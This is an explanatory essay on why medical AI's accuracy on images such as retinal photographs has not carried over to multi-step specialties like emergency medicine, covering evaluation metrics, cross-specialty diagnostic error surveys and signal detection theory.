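# Why the success of medical AI on images has not readily carried over to text-heavy and multi-step specialties

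## Reading one image and working up one patient

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns learned from examples to help diagnose or treat patients. Its best-documented successes are with images. Around 2016, programs began to match specialists at judging photographs of retinas and skin lesions and slides of tissue. The pooled studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, show high diagnostic accuracy in radiology, ophthalmology, pathology and endoscopy. There is less evidence of success in emergency medicine, internal medicine, primary care and psychiatry. Doctors in these fields base diagnoses on conversation, old notes and tests ordered one after another, and researchers have found it much harder to show that AI improves outcomes for their patients.

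Most of the image programs use deep learning. A deep-learning program passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the program's output with the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of examples, so nobody has to write a rule for what a haemorrhage looks like. A language model is a deep-learning system trained on text. It splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and learns to predict the next one. By repeating the prediction it produces free text, so it can answer a question, summarise a record or hold a conversation. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that the same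 input can yield different outputs, and that the phrasing of a request affects the quality of the answer.

### One photograph, one question

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, a program for primary care offices, was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image.

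*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that checks patients for retinopathy. Office staff take four photographs, and an algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and coverage. If they fall short, the operator tries again. Separate detectors then look for typical marks of the disease (tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding, fatty deposits), and another algorithm merges their outputs into a single result, which is whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. A positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye professional, and a negative one with an instruction to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs stay poor, the system reports that their quality is insufficient.

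A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the trial's reference standard, the verdict that counts as correct when scoring the system. Certified photographers took separate stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the system's pictures, and added a scan of retinal thickness. Graders placed each eye on an established severity scale, which they could do later and without meeting the patients. Of the 819 people with results from both the system and the centre, 198 had the disease by the centre's grading, and the system flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621.

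Much of the neatness comes from the narrow question the designers chose. Twenty-six people in the trial had retinal deposits or wasting that can be signs of a different disease, macular degeneration, and the system did not flag 13 of them. The trial did not count these as errors because the system's only task was to find retinopathy. A false alarm also does little harm, since an eye specialist examines everyone the system refers before any treatment begins.

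### One patient, many questions

In this invented case, a 61-year-old woman with diabetes comes to an emergency department with a heavy feeling in her chest that began ninety minutes ago. *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) recommends the steps that follow to American doctors. Chest pain accounts for more than 6.5 million emergency visits a year in the United States. Only 5.1% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies, including heart attacks, in which part of the heart muscle suddenly loses its blood supply. More than half have nothing wrong with the heart. Other possible causes range from a sore rib joint to conditions that can kill, such as a clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection) or a ruptured gullet. Doctors call a patient like her, who has a complaint but no diagnosis,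 undifferentiated.

Within ten minutes of her arrival, staff record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks show on it at once, and those patients go straight to treatment that reopens the artery. Hers is normal, but that does not rule out a heart attack. Blockages in certain arteries leave the standard tracing unchanged, and up to 6% of patients with an evolving coronary syndrome are sent home from emergency departments after a normal ECG. Nobody yet knows whether her tracing will stay normal, or whether it differs from an older one in another hospital's files.

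Meanwhile the doctor asks when the feeling started, what it is like, where it spreads, and what makes it better or worse. Each answer changes the next question. A sudden ripping pain that ran into the back would suggest aortic dissection, while a sharp pain on breathing in would make a coronary cause less likely. She reports pressure and nausea. The intensity of the pain is a poor guide to danger, and doctors often misjudge chest pain in women as harmless. The physical examination can be normal in an uncomplicated heart attack, and only about 30% of dissections produce a difference in pulse between the limbs, which is a classic sign. By the end of the conversation, the doctor has reordered the possible diagnoses but ruled out few of them. The record omits anything she did not mention and nobody asked about, and it does not show that anything is missing.

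The doctor next tests her blood for troponin, a protein that escapes from injured heart muscle, and the first value is low. A very low value on a sensitive test can rule out a heart attack by itself if symptoms began at least three hours before arrival. Hers began only ninety minutes before, so the doctor orders a second sample to be taken two hours later, and that one is higher. The rise means that her heart muscle is being injured now, but it does not identify the cause, because many conditions besides a blocked coronary artery raise troponin. This is the subject of *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2026).

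A heart attack is now the working diagnosis, and the standard treatment includes two drugs that keep platelets from clumping. According to *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* (2025), these drugs can be fatal to a patient with a torn aorta (dissection), and doctors who miss a dissection most often mistake it for an acute coronary syndrome. The ECG can also mislead them. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* (2025) identified 98 patients with a dissection or a closely related condition in a Swedish region with 630,275 emergency visits over two years. Emergency departments initially missed 16 of them, and 43% of the missed patients had ECG changes like those a heart attack produces, compared with 15% of those diagnosed on the first visit. A chest X-ray cannot exclude a tear. A CT scan of the aorta is a far better test, but it takes time and exposes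 her to radiation, and she probably does not have a tear.

So the doctor has to act on a probability, as doctors ordinarily do. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the proper aim as reducing uncertainty enough to make a good decision about treatment. The patient's response to treatment then provides further evidence, but it is weak, because patients may recover for other reasons and correct treatments sometimes fail.

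The last decision is whether to admit her, observe her or send her home. Because her troponin is rising, she stays in hospital. If the second value had been as low as the first, and a score based on her history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin had also been low, her risk of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days would have been under 1%. Gulati and colleagues consider it reasonable to send such patients home without urgent heart tests. For patients between these two groups, they advise observation and further testing, with the test chosen according to what the hospital has and does well. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) gives a goal of missing fewer than 1% of acute coronary syndromes, but reports that the actual miss rate is above 2%.

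This is multi-step care, in which each question, test or treatment depends on the result of the one before. Someone has to assemble the input, and an early omission carries through to the end. The possible answers include diseases nobody has yet considered. Much of the decision depends on clinical context, meaning everything relevant about the patient and the setting, such as her diabetes, the ninety minutes and the availability of a scanner at night. The reference standard also differs. The Swedish researchers found their missed cases by searching national registers for diagnoses made within 30 days of the visit. A chest-pain score is likewise judged by what happens to patients over the following month, which depends partly on the treatment they got. Psychiatry is harder still because it has few biological tests, and diagnosis rests largely on what patients report and clinicians observe.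 The disease may also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation among people without it, which signal detection theory describes as low discriminability.

These two kinds of work do not divide neatly by specialty, however. Reading the woman's ECG is a task with a fixed input, and a radiologist does more than read images. The National Academies divide medical imaging into phases: choosing the examination, preparing the patient, acquiring and analysing the image, reporting it, and fitting the result to the patient. A program that interprets an image covers part of one phase. It would be fairer to compare tasks than departments, and to ask how much of a department's work resembles the retinal task.

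### What the scores mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the retinopathy trial, the raw counts give 87% and 90%. Prevalence is the share of the group who have the disease. For a given sensitivity and specificity, it determines how likely a flagged person is to have the disease. The table shows the results of a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity in 1,000 people, first where one in ten has the disease and then where one in a hundred does.

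| Among 1,000 people | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |

The test is identical in both columns. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018) saw results like those in the right-hand column in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. Their system flagged 17 of 193 patients, but only two of the 17 had disease that needed referral. It missed no one who needed referral and correctly cleared 92% of those who didn't. The prevalence in Abràmoff's trial was about 24%, partly because the trial had recruited extra patients at higher risk. Among the 500 patients enrolled in the ordinary way, the prevalence was 19%.

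Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when a disease is rare. A program that declared every chest-pain patient free of acute coronary syndrome would be right about 95% of the time but miss every case.

Many systems output a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing systems, but a doctor works at one threshold, and McKinney and colleagues advise putting sensitivity and specificity first when the user will see only a yes or no.

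### How researchers test a system

In a reader study, clinicians and a system judge the same images, and researchers compare both with the reference standard. A vignette test does the same with written patient cases. Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, but the writer has already done the asking and sorting that took up most of the chest-pain visit. A vignette can also reveal the answer. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis case that mentions antibiotics a doctor would have prescribed only after suspecting sepsis.

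In an observational study, researchers follow ordinary care without deciding who gets the system. The patients include those with muddled accounts and missing notes, but if results improve after a hospital installs a program, the cause may be something else that changed in the same months. Researchers can also run a system silently, which *TRIAGE* (2026) describes as generating predictions on live patients without showing them to clinicians. This measures the system's accuracy on real arrivals but can't show what doctors would have done with the predictions.

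A randomised trial randomly assigns patients, clinicians or hospitals to get the system or not, so the groups differ on average only in whether they have it, and a later difference in results can be attributed to the system. Choosing which result to measure is difficult because a change in a doctor's recorded diagnosis is easy to link to the software but may not help the patient, while deaths matter most but have many other causes.

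### Three senses of success

"Success" in medical AI can mean accuracy on test cases, use in ordinary work, or better outcomes for patients. For the woman with chest pain, accuracy would mean that a program names the right disease from her stored case. Use in ordinary work would mean that it still does so at three in the morning with half the history missing, and that the doctor consults it and acts on its answer by ordering the scan or withholding the drugs. Better outcomes would mean that fewer people like her die, suffer lasting harm or have needless tests.

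Whether AI's success on images has carried over to other specialties depends on whether success means accuracy, use by doctors, or benefit to patients, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the three. An accurate system may go unused, and doctors may follow it in cases where the right diagnosis makes no difference to the patient. Fryback and Thornbury drew up a hierarchy for separating such questions in radiology in 1991. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with six levels: technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, effect on the radiologist's judgement, effect on treatment, effect on the patient's health, and costs and benefits to society. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026) calls the usual assumption that better accuracy brings better outcomes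 often invalid. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (2024) adds a seventh level for value at the particular hospital, because results from elsewhere may not hold there.

Antonissen and colleagues used the ladder to sort 421 papers on radiology AI products that had appeared since an earlier count in 2020. Of these, 241 examined stand-alone accuracy, and only 99 examined anything higher. Their search ended in March 2023, before the large trials of AI in breast screening had reported results, but until then the evidence for AI in radiology was mostly about accuracy on test images.

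## Surveys of how often clinicians err in each specialty

Doctors also appear to err less often when they read images than when they work up a patient from the first complaint, so some of the software's success may come from image reading being an easier task for anyone. Most writers still quote the figures in Berner and Graber (2008), *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, which put errors at 2 to 5% of cases in radiology and pathology and 10 to 15% in most other fields. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, also count dermatology among the visual specialties and put its rate at probably under 5%. They give higher figures of 28% for missed diagnoses in autopsies of intensive-care patients and about 45% for psychiatry, and attribute much of the ranking to how clearly a disease stands out from the variation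 around it.

Researchers reached these numbers by different methods and in different groups of patients, so they do not form a single scale.

### Where the figures come from

Berner and Graber reviewed the literature on overconfident doctors and did not test the specialties side by side. Their low figure for radiology agrees with peer review, in which a second radiologist rereads a sample of a colleague's everyday examinations and records any disagreement. University of Texas researchers found errors in 4.4% of the readings they reviewed from six community hospitals. The rate in the RADPEER programme, which covered more than 250 radiologists and 20,000 examinations, was 3 to 3.5%.

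Peer reviewers are radiologists too, and they may also be wrong. *Let us talk about mistakes* describes a 1959 study by the radiologist L. Henry Garland, in which experts rated 5,000 chest films. They disagreed with one another on 30% of the films and with their own earlier readings on 21%. A reviewer who has seen the first report is more likely to repeat its mistake, so peer review probably misses some errors.

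Support for the 10 to 15% figure comes partly from autopsy series collected over several decades and partly from studies that compare admission and discharge diagnoses. Autopsy results vary a good deal, and *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* mentions post-mortem studies with rates as high as 40%. There is much less evidence for primary care. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* (Minué, Bermúdez-Tamayo and colleagues, 2014), which describes a planned study of breathless patients in Granada, assumes an error rate of 20%. It attributes the shortage of studies to the complexity of the diagnostic process and the lack of an established way to analyse it.

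The 28% for intensive care comes from *Diagnostic errors in the intensive care unit* (Winters, Custer and Galvagno, 2012), which pooled 31 studies comparing the diagnoses doctors made while patients were alive with autopsy findings. In 8% of cases, the missed disease may have caused or contributed to the death. The studies covered 5,863 autopsies, and hospitals had typically autopsied 43% of the patients who died, according to HospiMedica's *Numerous ICU Deaths Have Missed Diagnoses* (2013). Doctors and families are more likely to want an autopsy when a death puzzles them, which would push the rate up. But even if doctors had missed nothing in the other 57%, the rate among all deaths would still be about 12% (0.43 × 0.28). The studies leave out patients who survived, so 28% is not an error rate for intensive care as a whole.

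Not every missed diagnosis affected the patient's outcome. Fröhlich, Ryan and Murphy (2014), in *Are autopsy findings still relevant to the management of critically ill patients*, found a discrepancy in 21% of intensive-care autopsies at one university hospital, but only 2.4% had one that may have affected the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises a Mayo Clinic series of 100 deaths in which 16% had a major undiagnosed disease whose detection might have led to different treatment and longer survival.

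For psychiatry, Croskerry and colleagues cite an error rate of 45% from a paper by Silveira and Rockman. This rate is hard to interpret because psychiatry has so few biological tests. Researchers can only compare one clinical judgement with another, perhaps more careful, one, so the rate measures disagreement. By that measure, the rate for the readers in Garland's study was not much lower, at 30%.

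### The American review of emergency departments

*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is the most thorough attempt to count errors in one of the non-visual specialties. It screened 19,127 citations, kept 279 studies, and estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 4.4 to 7.1%. It also estimated that emergency doctors at first miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, 17% of strokes and 56% of spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection near the spinal cord. Doctors missed 4% of strokes that began with weakness and 40% of those that began with dizziness.

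The overall rate and the disease rates have different denominators. The 5.7% is a share of all visits, most of which involve neither a stroke nor a heart attack, while the 1.5% is a share of the patients who were having a heart attack.

Only two of the 279 studies had looked systematically for errors across all complaints, and the 5.7% is a weighted average of their results. At a Spanish hospital, researchers reviewed the charts of 250 patients who had come back unscheduled within 72 hours and 250 who had not. They found errors in 20% of the patients who returned and 4% of the others. Because fewer than 1% of patients returned, the calculated rate for everyone the department sent home is 4.1%. That 4% is ten patients, so most of an estimate for 130 million American visits is based on about ten charts. At a Swiss hospital, researchers followed 755 patients admitted from the emergency department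 and compared the emergency diagnosis with the main diagnosis at discharge. The two differed in 42% of patients, and the difference was clinically meaningful in 12.3%.

The review's estimate of deaths is even weaker. Newman-Toker and colleagues extrapolated to 250,000 American deaths a year from a Canadian study of 503 patients, one of whom died after a delayed diagnosis. With only one death, the confidence interval for the death rate runs from 0.005% to 1.1% of visits. The researchers called this range implausibly wide and used other data on deaths to narrow it to between 0.1% and 0.4%.

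The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and its sister organisations objected at once. Their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) argues that the review misunderstands the emergency doctor's job, which is to stabilise patients and rule out immediate threats to life, often with very little information. On this view, a doctor who excludes a heart attack and writes "chest pain" has done the job properly, and if the ward later finds the cause, the first diagnosis was preliminary rather than wrong. The letter also points out that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still has none, so neither country's hospital can stand in for an American one. The review's ranking of the most harmful errors relied heavily on malpractice claims, which count alleged errors but not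 the total number of patients treated. ACEP wanted the single overall rate removed.

Researchers who study diagnostic error disagreed about the review. In ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), Hardeep Singh, who has measured error rates since 2005, accused it of cherry-picking. Jeremiah Schuur, a patient-safety specialist, calculated that for the review's figures to be right, emergency doctors would have to miss one diagnosis every shift, which did not match what he had seen when reviewing cases. Mark Graber, a co-author of the 2008 figures and a peer reviewer of the review, thought it was honest about which studies it had used and said that few good ones existed.

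A newer Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026), followed 515 patients from the emergency department to the medical wards. It counted the emergency diagnosis as correct if nobody could reasonably have identified the disease at the time, which meets much of ACEP's complaint about preliminary diagnoses. It still found a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis in 10.1% of patients. Replacing the 12.3% with this rate, and weighting by the American share of visits that end in admission (about one in eight), lowers the overall estimate from 5.7% to about 4.8%.

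The objection about training is more serious. The doctors in Ackfeld's study were on average under 28 years old, and when a specialist took part in the emergency assessment, the odds of a discrepancy were less than a third as high. A department with more experienced staff might therefore do much better, but reweighting the data from two European hospitals cannot show how much better.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) used American data on 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions. The patients were aged 65 and over and on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In 4.5% of admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some older people visit an emergency department in any nine-day period for unrelated reasons, so the researchers subtracted the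 rate in a comparison group, about 1.2%, to reach an estimated error rate of 3.2%. For spinal abscess the rate was 15.6%, far below the 56% in the AHRQ review. The method misses patients who were admitted under the wrong diagnosis and patients whose disease nobody ever identified, so these rates are probably too low.

The way researchers look for errors can change the measured rate more than the choice of specialty does. One team twice studied how often diagnostic mistakes harmed patients at the same two emergency departments in Ottawa. They found such harm in 2.0% of patients when they telephoned them two weeks later, but in only 0.11% when they searched records for patients who had come back. The telephone study enrolled only patients from the high-acuity areas, which may account for part of the difference, but this eighteenfold gap is much larger than the threefold gap between radiology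 and general medicine.

### Errors out of how many

Garland noticed in the 1950s that an error rate depends on its denominator. He had upset his profession by showing that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of chest films with signs of disease and wrongly reported disease on about 2% of the clear ones. He gave the example of a reader with 100 films, 10 of them abnormal, who misses three of the abnormal films and raises two false alarms. The reader has made five mistakes in 100 films, an error rate of 5%, but has missed 30% of the abnormal films.

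Modern figures show the same split. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, give an error rate of about 33% for abnormal studies and about 4% for a typical workload of normal and abnormal studies together. Both can be true at once. If *p* is the share of films that are abnormal, *m* the share of abnormal films that the reader misses and *f* the share of normal films that set off a false alarm, then

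overall error rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 12% of films are abnormal and readers miss 33% of those, the overall error rate is about 4% (0.12 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04), ignoring false alarms. With Garland's 2% false-alarm rate included, only about 6.5% of films need to be abnormal to produce the same overall rate. The low rate that Berner and Graber quote for radiology is therefore due in good part to the many normal films, on which there is little to miss.

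The 12% is a back-calculation, not a count from actual films. In a hospital where a third of scans were abnormal, a 33% miss rate would produce errors in 11% of all scans. If peer reviewers there still reported a 4% error rate, either everyday abnormalities would have to be easier to spot than those in research sets, or the reviewers would be missing many of the same things as the first readers.

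The table sets the radiology figures beside those for emergency medicine with matching denominators.

| Errors as a share of | Radiology | Emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that comes in | about 4% of examinations | 5.7% of visits |
| Cases in which disease is present | about 33% of abnormal studies | 1.5% of heart attacks, 17% of strokes, 56% of spinal abscesses |

Emergency doctors and radiologists have similar error rates when errors are counted as a share of all cases. Among patients who have the disease in question, emergency doctors err less often than radiologists on heart attack and stroke but more often on spinal abscess. Newman-Toker and colleagues also cite an error rate of 6.3% in American primary care clinics, well under the usual 10 to 15%. In their reply to the emergency doctors, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) describe the emergency rate as very similar to the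 rates in primary care and on hospital wards.

The comparison in the lower row of the table is no fairer than Berner and Graber's. Researchers often choose the films for a reader test, and choosing hard cases raises the error rate in any specialty. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors worked through five difficult hormone cases and got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. The heart-attack figure benefits from a good blood test and from doctors routinely looking for that one disease in nearly everyone with chest pain.

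### Which errors count, and against whom

Some of the remaining difference arises because hospitals store images, so a colleague can reread one years later, but nobody can repeat a past conversation or physical examination. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives this as the reason there is less research on error in other specialties. Mistakes on images are also easier to prove, which helps explain why missed fractures come first among emergency errors in malpractice claims and incident reports. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that emergency doctors miss only about 1% of fractures, or some 20,000 a year in the United States.

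Misdiagnosed dizziness is a much larger problem, but it hardly appears in those lists. Probably more than a million Americans a year go to an emergency department with a harmless inner-ear disorder. In a recent trial, emergency teams failed to diagnose 59 of 68 such patients, even with brain scans and specialist consultations available. A specialist who had only a brief history and recordings of the patients' eye movements failed to diagnose 18. At the emergency teams' rate, doctors miss more than 800,000 cases a year, and there is no image that could later prove the error. If errors in other bedside diagnoses also go uncounted, the gap between the visual specialties and the rest is wider than the surveys show.

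Radiologists also start later in the process than a doctor who sees a patient before there is any diagnosis. By the time a scan reaches them, another doctor has decided that the patient needs one, which part of the body to scan and usually what to look for. If an emergency doctor mistakes a dizzy patient's stroke for an ear complaint and orders no scan, the miss counts against the emergency department because the radiologist had nothing to misread. If an omission in the history leads to a scan of the wrong area, a peer reviewer who rereads the scan may find nothing wrong with the report. However, a poor or misleading history can also cause radiologists' own misses, according to Waite and colleagues.

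Feedback may reduce errors less than one would expect. A radiologist can often compare a report with a biopsy or a later scan, while an emergency doctor seldom learns what happened to a patient who went home. If the Spanish sample is representative, 96% of that emergency department's errors were in patients who did not return. Yet Waite and colleagues conclude that radiologists' error rate on abnormal films has not improved in seven decades, so their feedback has not made them noticeably better at finding disease.

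*Impact of diagnostic errors on adverse outcomes* allows a more direct comparison because it covers both groups' errors in one set of patients. It examined about 1,050 return visits to emergency care at which patients had a repeat CT or MRI scan, and traced 59 to a radiologist's misdiagnosis, 62 to a late radiology report and 110 to an error by the treating clinician. Clinicians' errors were nearly twice as common as misread scans, a smaller difference than Berner and Graber's but in the same direction. The sample leaves out everyone who did not come back for another scan, and the clinicians were responsible for the whole visit while the radiologists were responsible for one step of it. It is reasonable to conclude that a visit goes wrong more often than the reading of a scan within it. None of these surveys tested whether radiologists are more accurate than emergency doctors on tasks of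 equal difficulty.

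## Signal, noise and the difficulty of a diagnosis

A fair comparison of specialties needs a measure of diagnostic difficulty that does not depend on how cautious the diagnostician is. Signal detection theory provides one. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and psychologists used it to study how people detect faint tones and lights against a noisy background. David Green and John Swets wrote the standard account in 1966. Croskerry and colleagues apply the theory to medicine, treating the pattern a disease produces as the signal and whatever hides or imitates that pattern as the noise. In their account, specialties rank by error rate largely according to how much noise they face, with the least in the visual specialties and the most in psychiatry.

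### Two groups and a threshold

Signal detection theory treats a diagnosis as a choice between two states, sick and healthy, based on a single number that sums up the evidence. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares this to looking down a street on a foggy night, when a faint outline, the sound of steps and a trace of perfume add up to an impression that someone is coming. In medicine the number may be a troponin level, a program's score or a radiologist's sense of how abnormal a shadow looks. Sick people score higher on average, but both groups vary, so some healthy people score higher than some sick ones.

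To decide, the doctor needs a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which healthy scores average 0, sick scores average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 flags 93% of the sick and 31% of the healthy. A threshold of 1, where the two curves cross, flags 84% and 16%, and a threshold of 1.5 flags 69% and 7%. The patients are the same in all three cases, so these differences come only from how cautious the doctor is in setting the threshold.

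Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 2. Researchers can recover it from results at any threshold:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. All three thresholds give a d′ of 2, although doctors using them would have very different records. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute part of the disagreement that Garland found among radiologists to such differences in threshold. Radiologists later learned to read every film with a low threshold and then reread the suspicious ones with a high one.

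Where the threshold should sit depends on how common the disease is and how much each mistake costs. Landy gives the rule, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(healthy ÷ sick) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the second term is zero and the best threshold is the neutral one, d′/2. Suppose d′ = 2 for chest-pain patients, 5.1% of whom have an acute coronary syndrome. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the best threshold would be about 2.5, and the doctor would miss 68% of the cases. If a miss were a hundred times as bad (an invented ratio), the best threshold would be about 0.16, and the doctor would catch 97% of the cases but also flag 44% of the patients without the syndrome. When one group is much larger or one error is much worse, people usually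 move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

The AUC follows from d′ as well. Pick one sick and one healthy person at random and subtract the healthy score from the sick one. The difference averages d′, and because the two spreads add, its standard deviation is √2. The chance that the sick person scores higher is therefore

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92.

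### A toy comparison

If a clinic has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and its doctor uses the neutral threshold, misses and false alarms are equally common, and the overall error rate is Φ(−d′/2). The table starts from error rates close to those that Croskerry and colleagues quote for the visual specialties, for general and emergency medicine, and for psychiatry.

| Error rate in the toy clinic | d′ | AUC |
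|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1 | 0.998 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| 45% | 0.25 | 0.57 |

These figures illustrate the theory but are not measurements of any specialty. The surveys counted errors in groups with very different shares of sick people, and nobody recorded the diagnostic thresholds. A doctor who clears everyone can have a low error rate where disease is rare, but always has a d′ of zero. Stanislaw and Todorov also doubt the assumption that the sick and healthy groups have the same spread. It looks shaky in medicine because sick people range from barely to gravely ill. Checking it takes graded judgements ("probably", "certainly"), which the surveys did not collect.

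### How clearly a disease shows itself

Croskerry and colleagues arrange diseases by how clearly they show themselves, which they call manifestness. Shingles is at the clear end because few other rashes form very painful clusters of blisters on reddened skin, in a strip served by one or two nerves, that stop at the midline of the body. Common injuries and textbook cases come next. Noise then increases with symptoms that have many possible causes, about 25 for chest discomfort and about 300 for headache. Further along are common diseases without their usual signs, such as the third or so of acute coronary syndromes that occur without chest pain, followed by rare conditions such as a stroke in a child. At the far end are fibromyalgia, irritable bowel syndrome and symptoms that doctors cannot explain.

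This line combines several different problems. Doctors may miss a child's stroke despite clear signs because they do not expect it. In Landy's rule, rarity raises the best threshold but does not change d′. If one child in 50,000 had a stroke, a doctor with a d′ of 4.1 who weighed misses and false alarms equally would do best with a threshold that missed 72% of the strokes. Unexplained symptoms pose a different problem, because there may be no distinct disease to form the second curve.

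Diagnosis is difficult partly because many diseases share symptoms. There are probably fewer than 200 symptoms for the roughly 19,000 diseases in the World Health Organization's classification. The 19,900 possible pairs of 200 symptoms would be enough to tell these diseases apart only if each disease always produced its own pair. But symptoms vary widely within a single disease, and the American psychiatric manual allows 636,120 combinations that qualify as post-traumatic stress disorder. Laboratory results can be ambiguous too. A raised level of D-dimer, a fragment released when blood clots dissolve, can mean a clot in the lungs, a torn artery or something harmless.

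A longer list of candidates also makes errors more likely. Stanislaw and Todorov describe tasks in which a person must pick the one true signal out of several items. With a d′ of 2, the person chooses correctly between two items 92% of the time. With 25 equally likely items, each with its own independent evidence, the same d′ gives a correct choice only about half the time.

### What the next finding is worth

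Even perfectly reliable yes-or-no questions, each splitting the remaining candidates in half, would have to number at least five for chest discomfort and nine for headache. Real findings are less reliable, so doctors need more of them. The theory gives their combined worth when the findings are independent, meaning that among people with the same diagnosis one finding does not predict another. The best method multiplies each finding by its own d′ and adds up the results. The averages of the two groups then differ by the sum of the squared d′ values, and the spread of the total is the square root of that sum. Dividing the first by the second gives

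combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + d′₃² + …)

For findings of equal strength, this is the rule in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) that N independent cues improve d′ by up to √N. In the toy clinic, one finding with a d′ of 1 gives an error rate of 31%. Four independent findings of that strength give a d′ of 2 and an error rate of 16%. Correlated findings add less because they partly repeat each other. The right-hand column shows the results when any two findings have a correlation of 0.5 among people with the same diagnosis.

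| Findings, each with d′ = 1 | Error if independent | Error if correlated (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 28% |
| 4 | 16% | 26% |
| 9 | 7% | 25% |
| 17 | 2% | 25% |

Seventeen independent findings together separate the diagnoses as well as a single image with a d′ of 4.1. With the correlated findings, the error never falls below 24%, however many the doctor collects. This is a reason to order a troponin test for the woman with chest pain instead of asking a fifth question about her pain, because the blood test draws on a different source of information.

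Correlation can also help. An old ECG carries no evidence about whether she is having a heart attack today, so its own d′ is zero. But it shows what her tracing normally looks like, so a doctor who compares the two can subtract her usual quirks from the new one. If the new tracing has a d′ of 1 and the quirks of the two have a correlation of 0.8, the comparison raises d′ to 1.7 and lowers the toy error from 31% to 20%. When the old tracing is in another hospital's files, it helps only if the doctor knows to ask for it.

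Care takes several steps because one finding rarely separates the candidate diagnoses and collecting every finding is impractical. Each result changes which diagnoses remain, and so which finding would best separate them. A finding also loses value as others accumulate. Adding one with a d′ of 0.5 to evidence that already has a d′ of 2 lowers the error in the toy model only from 15.9% to 15.1%, so at some point a sensible doctor stops. The more common worry is that doctors stop too soon, which Croskerry and colleagues call premature closure. They trace some of it to "unpacking failure", in which the doctor does not draw out enough of the history to think of the right disease.

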